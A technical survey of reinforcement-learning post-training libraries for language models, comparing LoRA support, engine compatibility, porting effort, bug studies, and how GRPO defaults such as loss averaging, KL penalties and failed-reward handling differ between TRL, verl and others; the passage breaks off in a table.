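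A team with few GPUs may be unable to train a large model without LoRA. verl's *RL(HF) algorithms with LoRA Support* includes settings for reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-72B with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. By the usual estimate of 16 bytes per parameter, training all of that model's weights would need more than a terabyte of memory for the weights, gradients and optimiser state, but the eight GPUs have 640 gigabytes in total.

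Thirteen of the sixteen libraries in the survey supported LoRA in some form, and Hugging Face sorted most of their implementations into three families:

- **PEFT**, Hugging Face's own adapter library, is the most common choice. It has a standard file format and works with any training loop built on Transformers. It can still clash with an engine. To use it with ZeRO stage 3, ROLL has to switch off gradient checkpointing, a technique that saves memory by recomputing intermediate values.
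- **Megatron-Bridge** provides LoRA for models that Megatron splits in several ways at once. verl and SkyRL use it when they train with Megatron, and MILES uses it too.
- **Custom implementations** exist in NeMo-RL, PRIME-RL and Tunix. PRIME-RL's can train several adapters in one run, and Tunix's is written for JAX.

All three families use the same formula, but their adapters are not interchangeable. PEFT relies on particular matrix names and a particular division of the model into layers, and a custom module may use others. Megatron joins the three attention matrices (query, key and value) into one, while the Hugging Face version of a model such as Qwen3 keeps them separate. An adapter for the joined matrix has a single $A$ for all three, so it converts easily into three adapters, each with a copy of that $A$. Combining three adapters with different $A$ matrices into one generally requires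 up to three times the rank. Megatron-Bridge offers a variant that keeps the three adapters separate, and MILES saves its adapters in both formats.

Hugging Face described the custom adapters as incompatible with PEFT. This is now only partly true for NeMo-RL, because NVIDIA's *LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation)* documents a script that exports adapters trained with Megatron to PEFT's format or merges them into the base model.

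LoRA often worked on one of a library's engines but not on another. NeMo-RL supported LoRA for SFT, DPO and GRPO on DTensor, its FSDP2-based engine, but only for SFT on Megatron. ROLL officially supported LoRA only with DeepSpeed, and its Megatron version was experimental. In open-instruct, the configuration had fields for LoRA, but the reinforcement learning trainer never created the adapter, so LoRA worked only for SFT and DPO.

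NeMo-RL no longer has this gap. NVIDIA now lists LoRA support for all three methods on both engines. The survey may have been wrong about this when it appeared, because NVIDIA's GitHub page for the project has an entry dated 4 February 2026 that lists all of these combinations. NVIDIA's *Releases* lists LoRA for GRPO and DPO as new in version 0.6.

The survey listed LoRA support in AReaL only with FSDP2, but AReaL's *LoRA Reference* now also lists it with Megatron if the inference engine is vLLM. FSDP2 supports LoRA with both vLLM and SGLang, while Archon, the library's third training engine, supports it with neither. In verl's FSDP version, the inference engine affects how much data the trainer must send after each update. With vLLM, the trainer can send only the small adapter. With SGLang, as of the page's last update in early 2026, it had to merge the adapter into the model and send all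 the weights, about 14 gigabytes for a model of 7 billion parameters.

Even where both engines support LoRA, switching between them can change the experiment. NVIDIA's example settings for DTensor have a rank of 8 and an $\alpha$ of 32, so the adapter's output is multiplied by 4. Its Megatron settings have a rank of 32 and the same $\alpha$, which gives a multiplier of 1 and four times as many trainable parameters. In verl, the Megatron version ignores the rank that users set for FSDP and reads a different field, where the documented default of 0 turns LoRA off. Someone who switched engines without moving that setting would train the full model or run out of memory.

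Adapters are even harder to support for mixture-of-experts models, because most of the weights are in the experts and each expert needs its own adapter. Hugging Face estimates that a model with 64 experts has more than 200 adapters, compared with about 20 for an ordinary model, and expert parallelism spreads them across many GPUs. In March, Hugging Face found explicit support in ART and PRIME-RL and possible support in MILES, but no documentation of expert adapters for verl. A month later, a speaker at the PyTorch Conference described training trillion-parameter models with adapters on the expert layers, using verl, Megatron-Bridge and vLLM. AReaL now documents LoRA for mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3's, but only with Megatron and vLLM.

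### Methods

A library's makers also decide which methods to include, and libraries built for very large reinforcement learning runs often leave out preference optimisation. In its comparison of nine libraries, published with TRL 1.0, Hugging Face gave OpenRLHF, verl and PRIME-RL the highest marks for scale among those that users run themselves. The table lists no preference training for verl or PRIME-RL, and only DPO for OpenRLHF. TRL, OAT and LLaMA-Factory have the widest choice of preference methods but get lower marks for scale. LLaMA-Factory's only reinforcement learning method is PPO. PipelineRL has GRPO but neither SFT nor preference optimisation. A researcher who wants to compare DPO with GRPO on a very large model may therefore need a different library for each.

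TRL's developers drew up that table and gave TRL the top mark in every row except scalability. They also say that nobody should judge TRL best on every axis, and they label some rows as qualitative judgments. The choice of libraries to compare probably matters more than the marks. The table leaves out NeMo-RL, which supports SFT, DPO and GRPO as well as expert parallelism through Megatron, according to NVIDIA's *Features and Roadmap*. It also leaves out open-instruct and ms-swift, which both cover all three methods. With these libraries included, the split between large-scale reinforcement learning and preference optimisation looks like a common pattern with clear exceptions.

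Some of the table's entries are also doubtful or have changed. The table shows no LoRA support for PipelineRL, though Hugging Face's survey had listed LoRA support three weeks earlier. verl still appears to lack DPO for ordinary text models, but *DPO Training* documents it for verl-omni, a related project for multimodal models. The developers ran DPO with LoRA on Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, using four H800 GPUs. Each step took about 107 seconds for 64 training samples.

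### SFT, DPO and GRPO on one mixture-of-experts model

Suppose a team wants to train Qwen3-30B-A3B with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO, using LoRA at every stage. The table combines Hugging Face's March comparisons with newer documentation from the libraries' developers.

| Library | SFT | DPO | GRPO | LoRA | Expert parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ms-swift | yes | yes | yes | all three methods | yes |
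| NeMo-RL | yes | yes | yes | all three methods | with Megatron |
| TRL | yes | yes | yes | all three methods | planned in March 2026 |
| open-instruct | yes | yes | yes | SFT and DPO in March 2026 | none listed |
| verl | yes | no | yes | yes | with Megatron |
| PRIME-RL | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| LLaMA-Factory | yes | through TRL | no | yes | none listed |

The team can do everything in ms-swift, according to its developers. They mark SFT, DPO and GRPO as each working with LoRA and with mixture-of-experts models when Megatron does the training, but LoRA and mixture-of-experts have separate ticks, so the combination may not have been tested with every method. Traditionally, the team would have to convert the Hugging Face checkpoint to Megatron's format, train, and convert the result back for each run. The conversion command can also test whether the converted model computes the same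 values, but this takes more time and memory on large mixture-of-experts models. A newer component, Mcore-Bridge, reads and writes Hugging Face checkpoints directly, so the team can skip both conversions.

Installing ms-swift for Megatron training is less simple because it needs several extra packages, including NVIDIA's Transformer Engine and a version of FlashAttention no newer than Transformer Engine supports. The listed requirements also include a version of TRL below 1.0, so a team that wants a current version of TRL for other work would need a second software environment.

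NeMo-RL is the other library in the table with everything the team needs. It has no ready-made recipe for DPO with LoRA, so the team would take an ordinary DPO configuration and switch LoRA on. After each stage, the team could merge the adapter into the model and export a standard Hugging Face checkpoint as the starting point for the next stage.

The team has more work to do if it already uses TRL and wants verl only for the large GRPO run. TRL can do the first two stages, but they may be slow without expert parallelism. They produce a PEFT adapter, which verl can load and continue training with FSDP if the directory contains the adapter's weights and configuration file. But expert parallelism in verl comes with Megatron, where LoRA uses Megatron-Bridge's implementation. To train with Megatron, the team must convert the adapter or merge it into the model, and merging turns a small file into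 a checkpoint of about 60 gigabytes.

Merging can also change what GRPO optimises if the run has a KL penalty. A library can save memory by using the policy with its adapter switched off as the reference model. That reference is the original Qwen model from before SFT if GRPO continues to train the old adapter, but the model after DPO if the team has merged that adapter and started a new one. Two teams could therefore use the same data and the same $\beta$ but hold their policies close to different models.

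The team also has to prepare the data. Each of the three methods takes a different kind of data, so some of this work would remain even in a single library, but moving from TRL to verl adds more. TRL loads datasets directly from the Hugging Face Hub, while verl connects to the Hub only for models, so the team has to put the GRPO prompts into files that verl can read. It also has to make sure that both libraries format conversations the same way. In ms-swift, the Megatron trainers share their data and formatting code with the rest of the library.

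## How much extra engineering work does fragmentation cause?

Moving a project from one library to another clearly takes extra work. The share of a team's total work that comes from fragmentation is harder to estimate, because large training runs are complicated and would still need debugging if only one library existed. A useful test is whether a piece of work would disappear, or need doing only once, if everyone shared one library.

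### From installation to upgrades

A post-training library, its training engine and its inference engine must all work with the same versions of PyTorch and of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs. In *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who train or deploy language models and eight developers of the underlying software. One user lost hours installing MindSpeed, a training toolkit for Huawei's Ascend chips, because support for the Apex package was missing and versions conflicted. Another installed a framework on an NVIDIA A100 without errors, but training crashed on the first forward pass because the GPU driver and the prebuilt CUDA code were incompatible, which wasn't documented. A shared post-training library would prevent some version conflicts, but it would still depend on drivers and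 CUDA.

Mu and colleagues added a category for conversion between Hugging Face and Megatron formats after it came up in the interviews as a growing problem. Checkpoint faults waste engineering time because they often produce no warning. When one user resumed a Megatron run from a checkpoint, the loading function skipped the optimiser weights that didn't match, without a warning. The loss stopped improving, and the user took days to notice. The same user then failed to export the model to ONNX, a format for moving models between tools, because some custom operations in the attention layers were not documented in either Megatron or the converter. The export problem results from having several formats, but the loading fault could also happen in a single library.

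Reward code is harder to move between libraries than it looks, because they differ in what they do when an answer checker crashes or times out. For *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) read the code of 50 training and evaluation repositories to see how each handled failures. In Verifiers, a response whose reward function crashes gets a score of zero, which counts towards the group's average. Suppose three responses score 1, 1 and 0, and the checker crashes on a fourth. The average falls from 0.67 to 0.5, so each correct response is 0.5 above the average instead of 0.33. One of verl's reward managers also gives zero when a check times out. TRL marks a missing score as "not a number" and leaves it out when adding up a response's rewards, while OpenRLHF records an empty value if a remote reward model fails. Anyone moving a reward function between these libraries has to learn these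 rules and may need extra code to make them agree.

Evaluation code is fragmented too. If the correct answer to a MATH problem is ½ and the model writes 0.5, OpenAI's simple-evals uses a language model to check whether the two are equal. Hugging Face's lighteval compares them after a symbolic clean-up and may not match them.

The best figures on porting methods come from *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026), which tracks the commit histories of seven libraries: TRL, verl, OpenRLHF, NeMo-RL, ROLL, slime and AReaL. By October 2026, 13 recent methods had each been added to at least three of these libraries, for a total of 70 additions. A single library would have needed only 13, so the other 57 repeated work already done elsewhere. Paper authors made only six of the 70 additions, while other named people made 40.

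Popular methods can spread quickly between libraries. GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for the whole response, reached TRL three days after its paper appeared. verl, OpenRLHF, ROLL and slime had it within a week, and all seven libraries have it now. Users can usually turn on a method like this with one or two settings, but the names differ, so anyone moving a configuration file between libraries has to translate them. For example, the setting for clip-higher, which raises the upper limit on the probability ratio, is `epsilon_high` in TRL and `clip_ratio_high` in verl, while slime and OpenRLHF each use yet another name.

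Of the 1,598 papers that proposed a general training method between January 2025 and June 2026, Pan found only 37 whose method had reached at least one of the libraries. A researcher who wants to use one of the other methods has to adapt the paper's code, if it was released, or write a new version. Fragmentation probably explains little of this gap. For 96% of the methods left out, Pan found no discussion citing the paper in any of the seven projects. If there were only one library, its maintainers would also have to choose which methods to include.

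A new model architecture needs code in each training and inference engine that will run it. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) criticises Megatron partly because adapting it to new models took extensive changes to the source code. *The Foundation Cracks* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug that could crash the inference engine vLLM on a Mistral model because the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, lacked an attribute that vLLM tried to use. vLLM's developers often test their version of a model by comparing its output with that of the Transformers version. This catches many mistakes, but an error in Transformers can pass into vLLM unnoticed.

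Finally, developers have to keep up with changes in software they don't control. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Colossal-AI, a training engine from HPC-AI Tech. PyTorch 2.0 renamed a class that adjusts the learning rate, so Colossal-AI's developers had to make their code check the PyTorch version and import the matching name. In another case, a missing attribute in DeepSpeed crashed Llama training in OpenRLHF, and OpenRLHF's users asked DeepSpeed's developers for a workaround. TRL's developers promised a stable interface with version 1.0, but they don't control changes to PyTorch or vLLM.

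### The arithmetic of integration

Suppose a library's developers want to offer five algorithms, three training engines and two inference engines, in any combination. If each of the 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations had its own code, the developers would write 30 programs, and a sixth algorithm would require six more. With shared interfaces, which define how the parts exchange data, they would write each part once, for a total of 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 components, and a sixth algorithm would add one.

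Shared interfaces save much less work in testing, because parts that work separately can still fail together. In AReaL, for example, LoRA works with only three of the six possible pairs of training and inference engines. Testing with LoRA both on and off doubles the 30 combinations to 60, and testing both ordinary and mixture-of-experts models doubles them again to 120.

Developers can save time by covering every pair of parts in their tests instead of every full combination. In the example with 30 combinations, 15 well-chosen runs are enough. However, those runs can miss a fault that appears only when a particular algorithm, training engine and inference engine are used together.

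Jiang and colleagues found that even within the Transformers library, tests of functions with dozens of settings often tried only one combination. For the Idefics2 model, the tests ran a function with caching off but never with it on, so they missed bugs that occurred with caching on. Of the 230 Transformers bugs in the study, existing tests had caught only 14 when the bugs first entered the code.

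Developers do less work than the figure of 30 programs suggests, because nobody writes all of them. Most libraries support only a few combinations, so much of the burden falls on users, who find that a feature is missing.

### What the bug studies found

Three studies from 2025 counted problems in the software that post-training libraries depend on:

- Yu and colleagues examined 308 fixed bugs, of which 168 were in DeepSpeed, 131 in Colossal-AI and nine in Megatron-LM.
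- Jiang and colleagues examined 313 bug fixes from 2024, of which 230 were in Transformers and 83 in vLLM.
- Mu and colleagues, alongside their interviews, classified 38,742 issue reports on 11 projects from January 2023 to April 2025. They counted 25,709 of these as bugs.

None of these samples comes from a dedicated post-training library such as TRL or verl, so the studies miss most of the code that connects those libraries to their engines, where fragmentation should cause the most extra work.

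Jiang and colleagues give the clearest breakdown of causes:

| Cause | Fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a programming interface | 114 | 36% |
| Algorithm implemented incorrectly | 95 | 30% |
| Incompatible interfaces | 37 | 12% |
| Wrong data types | 16 | 5% |
| Faults involving other packages | 10 | 3% |
| All other causes | 41 | 13% |

Incompatible interfaces and faults involving other packages are the categories most closely related to fragmentation, and together they make up 15% of the fixes. This is a rough estimate because it includes some incompatibilities between two versions of the same library, which would still happen if there were only one library, and it may leave out some misused interfaces that belonged to other projects. Incorrect algorithms mostly come from the difficulty of the code itself.

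In the larger sample, Mu and colleagues attribute 18.21% of bugs to mismatches between a framework and its environment, such as failed builds, clashing packages and unsupported hardware. That percentage appears to be a mistake, because their counts for the other nine categories add up to 19,441, which leaves 6,268 bugs, or 24%, for this one. Either figure overstates the effect of fragmentation, because a single library would also have to run on different chips and operating systems.

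Yu and colleagues found that the most common causes were misused interfaces, incorrect implementations, wrong configurations and missing checks. They also identified four causes specific to distributed software, including faulty communication between machines and processes that interfere with each other's data. All four would arise even in a single library that trained models on many GPUs.

Their most time-consuming examples also came from complexity within a single project. Colossal-AI's developers spent nearly five months adding support for modifying one basic data type in place, which required changing 1,775 lines in 37 files. Another fix took five developers about three and a half months because it involved four parts of the same engine. These cases were unusual. About 48% of the fixes needed no more than ten lines, and only about 6% of the bugs both stayed open for more than a month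 and drew more than ten comments.

Sharing code also has a drawback. At least 375 projects with more than 100 GitHub stars use DeepSpeed, so a bug in it can affect all of them. Its developers have to fix the bug only once, but until they do, many more people have to deal with it.

Together, the studies suggest that fragmentation causes a minority of the bugs in the engines, perhaps between a tenth and a quarter. The studies were not designed to measure this, and the share could be higher in the post-training libraries.

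Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives one practitioner's account of the same kind of work, covering runs on one or a few GPUs that included mathematics problems, a search agent and software repair. The book has chapters on framework traps, failures unrelated to the algorithm, and the need to record exact software versions. But several of the failures described in the preface had causes other than fragmentation. In one run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another case, a ranking based on 36 test examples changed when Verma used 500. A single shared library would not have prevented either problem. Verma also describes the trainer and the sampler computing different probabilities for the same tokens, which is closer to fragmentation because it involves two separate engines.

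### The cost of a slower library

People who can't easily switch libraries may also lose time to slow training. OpenRLHF's developers timed one epoch (a full pass through the training data) of GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the same hardware and hyperparameters, OpenRLHF took 1,657 seconds and an optimised version of TRL took 5,189 seconds. OpenRLHF was about 3.1 times as fast and saved 59 minutes.

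Those figures come from *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the library's own paper. Masters and colleagues cite them but did not repeat the runs. OpenRLHF's developers know their own library best, so they may have tuned it better than TRL. They tried to be fair in an earlier comparison, fixing bugs in DeepSpeed-Chat so that its faster generation mode would work with Llama 2. Even so, a test by an independent group would be more convincing. Red Hat (2025) likewise timed its own library, Async-GRPO, against TRL and verl.

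If the 59-minute saving per epoch is right, switching makes sense only for teams that train a lot. A team that spent 40 working hours moving its code would have to run about 41 epochs to save that much time. Switching is easier to justify if the GPUs are expensive, and harder if the team can do other work while the model trains.

The times that different libraries log aren't directly comparable. According to Masters and colleagues, TRL's step timer covers only the gradient computation and the weight update, while verl's covers the whole cycle, including generating rollouts. If generating rollouts takes 80 seconds and updating the model takes 20, TRL would log 20 seconds and verl 100 for the same work. Masters and colleagues estimate that the logged times can differ by up to a factor of five when rollouts take most of the time.

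The libraries also measure throughput differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable even on the same hardware. verl leaves out padding, the filler tokens that make responses equally long, while TRL reports its own measure of effective tokens. To compare the two fairly, engineers have to run the same complete job in each library and time it externally.

### Lost hours and coding agents

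None of these studies measured how many person-hours developers lose to fragmentation. Yu and colleagues had no access to records of debugging time, so they used three substitutes: how long a bug report stayed open, how many comments it received and how many lines the fix changed. All three can mislead, since a report can stay open for months while nobody works on it, and a one-line fix can take days to find. The interviews by Mu and colleagues come closer because they include accounts of hours or days lost to particular faults. But these accounts are memories of single incidents, and nine of the 11 users interviewed were students.

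Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, could reduce some of this work. Short fixes are an obvious use, and Yu and colleagues suggested combining language models with templates from earlier repairs. Porting a method should also be easier when an agent can copy the logic from a working version in another library.

Pan's counts are only indirect evidence of whether this has happened, because they show when methods arrived but not whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Three general methods first appeared in any of the seven libraries in the first quarter of 2025, ten in the fourth quarter, and nine in the first quarter of 2026. Agents may have contributed to that increase, but the number of papers grew much faster, and the share of methods included within 180 days fell from 6.9% to 1.3%.

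People would still have to review code even if it took less effort to write. Pan found that many proposals to the seven libraries remained open without a reply, so agents that wrote more proposals could just lengthen the queue. Mu and colleagues also cite GitHub maintainers who report spending time on a growing number of invalid AI-generated issues.

Testing is another limit, because an agent can produce a port that runs without errors but computes the wrong thing, and existing tests often miss such mistakes. Some faults appear only on large machines. Yu and colleagues describe a DeepSpeed bug that a user hit with eight 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs and 1,024 gigabytes of system memory. Another user tried to reproduce it on a smaller machine, but the run hung for an hour without reaching the error. An agent would also need access to the larger machine to reproduce the bug.

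## Does the same algorithm name mean the same computation in every library?

Two teams can both train with GRPO and still minimise different loss functions, because libraries differ in how they average per-token losses, scale rewards, penalise drift from the reference model, and treat responses that fail or run too long. A paper that names only the algorithm doesn't specify any of these choices.

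Even the word `grpo` in a configuration file means different things in different libraries. TRL's users get GRPO by choosing the GRPO trainer. Setting `loss_type` to `grpo` then selects a non-default way of averaging the token losses, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*. SWIFT's *Loss Types*, in the ms-swift documentation, uses the name in the same way. In verl's 2026 source code, `grpo` selects only the formula for the advantages, and separate settings control clipping and averaging.

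### Averaging the token losses

Let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the loss for token $t$ of response $i$. Loss aggregation is the rule that turns all these token losses into the one number that training minimises. Three rules are common:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{response}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}}{|y_i|} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}}{\sum_{i}|y_i|} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{GL}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\ell_{i,t}$$

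The first averages within each response and then across responses, as in the original GRPO formula. The second averages over all tokens together and comes from *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training on long chains of reasoning. The third comes from Dr. GRPO, a 2025 correction to GRPO, and divides by a fixed length $L$, usually the configured maximum response length.

Suppose a group has two responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, and $L$ is 2,000.

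| Rule | Share of the short response | Share of the long response | Weight of each short-response token | Weight of each long-response token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average per response | 50% | 50% | 1/200 | 1/2,000 |
| Average over all tokens | 9% | 91% | 1/1,100 | 1/1,100 |
| Fixed length | 9% | 91% | 1/4,000 | 1/4,000 |

The token average and the fixed length both keep the 1:10 ratio between the responses, but only the fixed length keeps the weight of each token constant across groups. If the next group had two responses of 100 tokens, that weight would rise to 1/200 under the token average and stay at 1/4,000 under the fixed length. Real batches contain many groups, so the weight changes less than this from one batch to the next.

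The overall scale of the loss matters less than the relative weights of its tokens. AdamW, TRL's default optimiser, largely cancels a constant factor in the loss, but not one that changes from batch to batch or differs between tokens in the same batch.

TRL and verl both document averaging the loss over all tokens as their default, although Masters and colleagues list this choice among three defaults that differ silently between TRL, verl and OpenRLHF. The two libraries do differ in how they implement the fixed-length rule. TRL divides by the configured maximum response length. verl divides by the width of the padded batch unless the user sets a number, and a comment in its code advises setting one to keep the scale consistent throughout training.

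### Length bias and Dr. GRPO

Averaging the loss per response makes training favour short responses when they are right and long ones when they are wrong. If two wrong answers have the same negative advantage, each token in a 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in a 100-token answer gets. If two correct answers of those lengths have the same positive advantage, each token in the shorter one gets ten times the reinforcement.

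*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argued that this bias makes responses artificially long, especially incorrect ones, and introduced Dr. GRPO as a remedy. The verl page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* lists three setting changes that turn ordinary GRPO into Dr. GRPO: averaging with a fixed length, not dividing by the standard deviation, and turning off the KL penalty in the loss.

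inclusionAI's *Group Relative Policy Optimization Done Right (Dr.GRPO)*, a page in AReaL's documentation, reports that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Masters and colleagues put the gain at 7.3 points over SimpleRL-Zero-7B and 15.7 over Prime-Zero-7B, and attribute it to loss aggregation alone, with no change to data, model or algorithm.

The scores show that a model trained with the corrected loss did well, but they don't isolate the effect of the correction. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, and other teams had trained the two models in the comparison. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 7.3 points is about two problems. The argument about token weights is more secure because it follows from the formula.

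Library developers responded to the length bias in the original GRPO rule. An earlier version of Hugging Face's GRPO page gives only the average per response. The 2026 version lists the token average as the default and advises against the original rule because of this bias. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* lists the same default, as expected, since Unsloth is built on TRL's trainers. According to inclusionAI's *grpo series*, AReaL's developers removed length normalisation from their default GRPO settings.

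As a result, "GRPO with TRL's default settings" refers to different losses in different years. A researcher who reruns an old script with a new version may get the new loss without changing any code. The token average reduces length bias but may not remove it entirely, according to the Dr. GRPO finding that Hugging Face reports. The divisor still depends on the responses, so extra tokens in one response reduce the weight of every token in the batch.

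### Dividing by the standard deviation

The standard deviation in the GRPO formula can be computed by dividing by the number of values or by that number minus one. In the earlier example of one correct answer in four, that answer's advantage is 1.73 with the first version and 1.5 with the second. verl calls PyTorch's standard function, which uses the second version by default. The simplified copy of TRL's code in *Overview of RL for LLMs* (2026) does the same. For a fixed group size, switching versions multiplies every advantage by the same factor, so the choice should rarely matter.

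Whether to divide by the standard deviation at all matters more, because division changes how much the model learns from easy and hard prompts. Suppose the policy answers two prompts eight times each, getting one right once and the other right four times. The sum of the absolute values of the advantages shows how strongly each prompt affects training. Without division, the sums are 1.75 for the harder prompt and 4 for the other, so the harder prompt has 44% as much influence. With division, it has 66% as much. Very easy prompts get the same boost. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* treats this as a second bias, towards questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly.

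Leaving out the division also has a drawback, because the size of the update then depends on the scale of the reward. Awarding 10 points for a correct answer instead of 1 makes every advantage ten times larger.

TRL and verl both divide by the group's standard deviation by default, and either can turn this off. TRL can also take the mean from the group and the standard deviation from the whole batch. AReaL's documentation lists both the mean and the standard deviation as batch-level under GRPO and describes this as the original formulation, but *DeepSeekMath* uses the group for both. The entry covers only one normalisation setting, so AReaL could still compare responses within a group at another step.

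When a run uses several reward functions, TRL by default adds the rewards and then normalises the sum. If one function gives 0 or 1 for correctness and another gives 0 to 100 for style, style will dominate. TRL can instead normalise each reward separately before adding them, which verl offers as a separate advantage estimator named GDPO.

### The KL penalty

Computing the exact KL divergence at each position would require the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, so libraries usually estimate it from the token that the policy sampled. If $q = \pi_{\text{ref}} / \pi_\theta$ is the ratio of the two probabilities for that token, the three common estimators are

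$$k_1 = -\log q \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log q)^2 \qquad k_3 = q - 1 - \log q$$

This example uses a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B. The policy gives each a probability of 50%, while the reference model gives A 25% and B 75%. The last column shows the average gradient with respect to the policy's log-odds for token A when the estimator is part of the loss.

| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average value | Average gradient |
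|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 | 0.275 |
| $k_3$ | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 | 0.250 |
| Exact KL | | | 0.144 | 0.275 |

On average, $k_1$ and $k_3$ have the right value but the wrong gradient. As a loss term, $k_1$ does not, on average, push the trained model back towards the reference model. A comment in verl's code makes the same point about gradients, and its `k3+` option reports the value of $k_3$ while training with the gradient of $k_2$.

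The gradient problem doesn't arise when the KL penalty is part of the reward, because training then treats it as a fixed score. TRL's GRPO trainer puts $k_3$ in the loss. verl can apply the penalty in either place, using $k_1$ in the reward and usually $k_3$ in the loss. Two runs with the same $\beta$ can therefore apply penalties of different strength.

With GRPO, putting the KL penalty in the reward can also turn small KL differences into large advantages. verl's advantage function adds up all the rewards for a response, including any KL penalty, before normalising the totals. Suppose all four answers to a prompt are correct and their penalties are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. If the penalty is in the loss, the rewards are equal and all four advantages are zero. If it is in the reward, dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16. The KL differences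 then affect the update as much as a real difference in quality would, and halving the KL coefficient $\beta$ would barely change the advantages.

By default, neither TRL nor verl applies a KL penalty in the loss. TRL sets $\beta$ to zero and doesn't load a reference model. nano-verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, which documents the same settings as verl, lists the KL loss as off, with a coefficient of 0.001 if the user turns it on. But verl's instructions for Dr. GRPO include turning the KL loss off, which suggests that the ordinary GRPO recipe has it on. If so, a user who copies that recipe would train with a penalty, but one who starts from the general defaults and changes only the advantage estimator would not.

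### Clipping and truncated responses

TRL and verl both use an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 for the upper clip limit by default, while *DAPO* recommends 0.28.

verl also has a second cap, for tokens with negative advantages. Suppose a token belongs to a wrong answer, its advantage is −1, and earlier updates have made it five times as likely. Under the standard formula its loss is 5, and training pushes its probability down. verl caps the loss at 3, and above the cap the gradient is zero, so the token has no effect on the update. TRL offers a similar cap through a setting named `delta`, which is off by default.

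These differences in clipping have no effect on the first update after the policy generates its responses, because every probability ratio is still 1. Hugging Face notes that TRL defaults to one update per batch, which makes the clipped formula equal to the unclipped one. Clipping starts to matter when a team reuses responses for several updates or trains on responses from older weights.

A library also needs a rule for responses that reach the length limit. Such a response usually has no final answer, so an answer checker gives it zero even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. *DAPO* recommends excluding these responses from the loss for stability. TRL has an option to do this but includes them by default. Its default limit is only 256 tokens, so a user who trains a reasoning model without raising it could cut off most of the responses.

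Excluding truncated responses also changes the weight of the remaining responses. If the 1,000-token response in the earlier example had been truncated, excluding it would raise the weight of each token in the short response from 1/1,100 to 1/100 under the token average. The change would be smaller in a full batch, but would grow with the share of truncated responses.

### How close are the defaults?

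The TRL column below comes from documentation written around version 1.6.0 in 2026. The verl column comes from verl's 2026 source code and two guides to its settings, *Config Explanation* and *训练配置参数与指标说明* (in Chinese).

| Choice | TRL | verl |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aggregation | average over all tokens | average over all tokens |
| Division by standard deviation | yes, within the group | yes, within the group |
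| KL penalty in the loss | off | off |
| Estimator if it is on | $k_3$ | $k_3$ |
| Upper clip limit | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Cap for negative advantages | none | 3 |

The two libraries agree on most of these choices, which is better than the long list of possible differences would suggest. The larger gap is between the defaults and the published recipes. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives settings for training in the manner of DeepSeek-R1, and at least five of them differ from TRL's defaults:

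| Setting | TRL default | DeepSeek-R1 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aggregation | over all tokens | per response |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0 | 0.001 |
| Clip setting $\varepsilon$ | 0.2 | 10 |
| Responses per prompt | 8 | 16 |
| Maximum response length | 256 | 32,768 |

The clip range runs from −9 to 11 when $\varepsilon$ is 10. The lower limit has no effect because a probability ratio is never negative, and the upper limit rarely has any.

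TRL has so many options that its name alone is a poor description of a run. Masters and colleagues found five incompatible variants of GRPO in one TRL configuration file. TRL's 2026 documentation lists eight loss types, three ways to scale rewards, and a choice between one probability ratio per token and one per response. Naming the library as well as the method narrows down the computation only if researchers also report the version and every setting they changed.

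### Failed rewards and the Rollout Cards audit

Libraries also differ in how they treat a failed reward check. The earlier example had rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and one failure. If the failure counts as zero, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.87 and the wrong answer −0.87. If the failure is dropped, the advantages are 0.58 and −1.15. Counting the failure as zero also trains the model to avoid the response whose check failed, although that response may have been correct.

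Verifiers uses the first rule. TRL ignores missing scores, but Hugging Face explains that this leaves out only that function's reward and keeps the response in the group. If there is only one reward function, the sum is zero, which is the same result as in Verifiers. If a second function gives 0.2 for good formatting, the response gets 0.2.

In one of Hugging Face's examples, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1, so a failed check that counts as zero would rank above a wrong answer.

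The widest survey of these rules is the audit by Masters and colleagues, published in May 2026 as part of *Rollout Cards*. They copied 50 repositories in April 2026, recorded the exact version of each, and looked for seven patterns in the code that can hide failures. These include turning an error into a zero, averaging only over the runs that finished, and discarding a whole episode because one tool call failed. They then rated each repository from 0 to 3:

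| Rating | Meaning | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | shows all failures next to the results | 0 |
| 1 | logs failures but leaves them out of the average without counting them | 9 |
| 2 | hides failures in ways that readers of the results can't detect | 31 |
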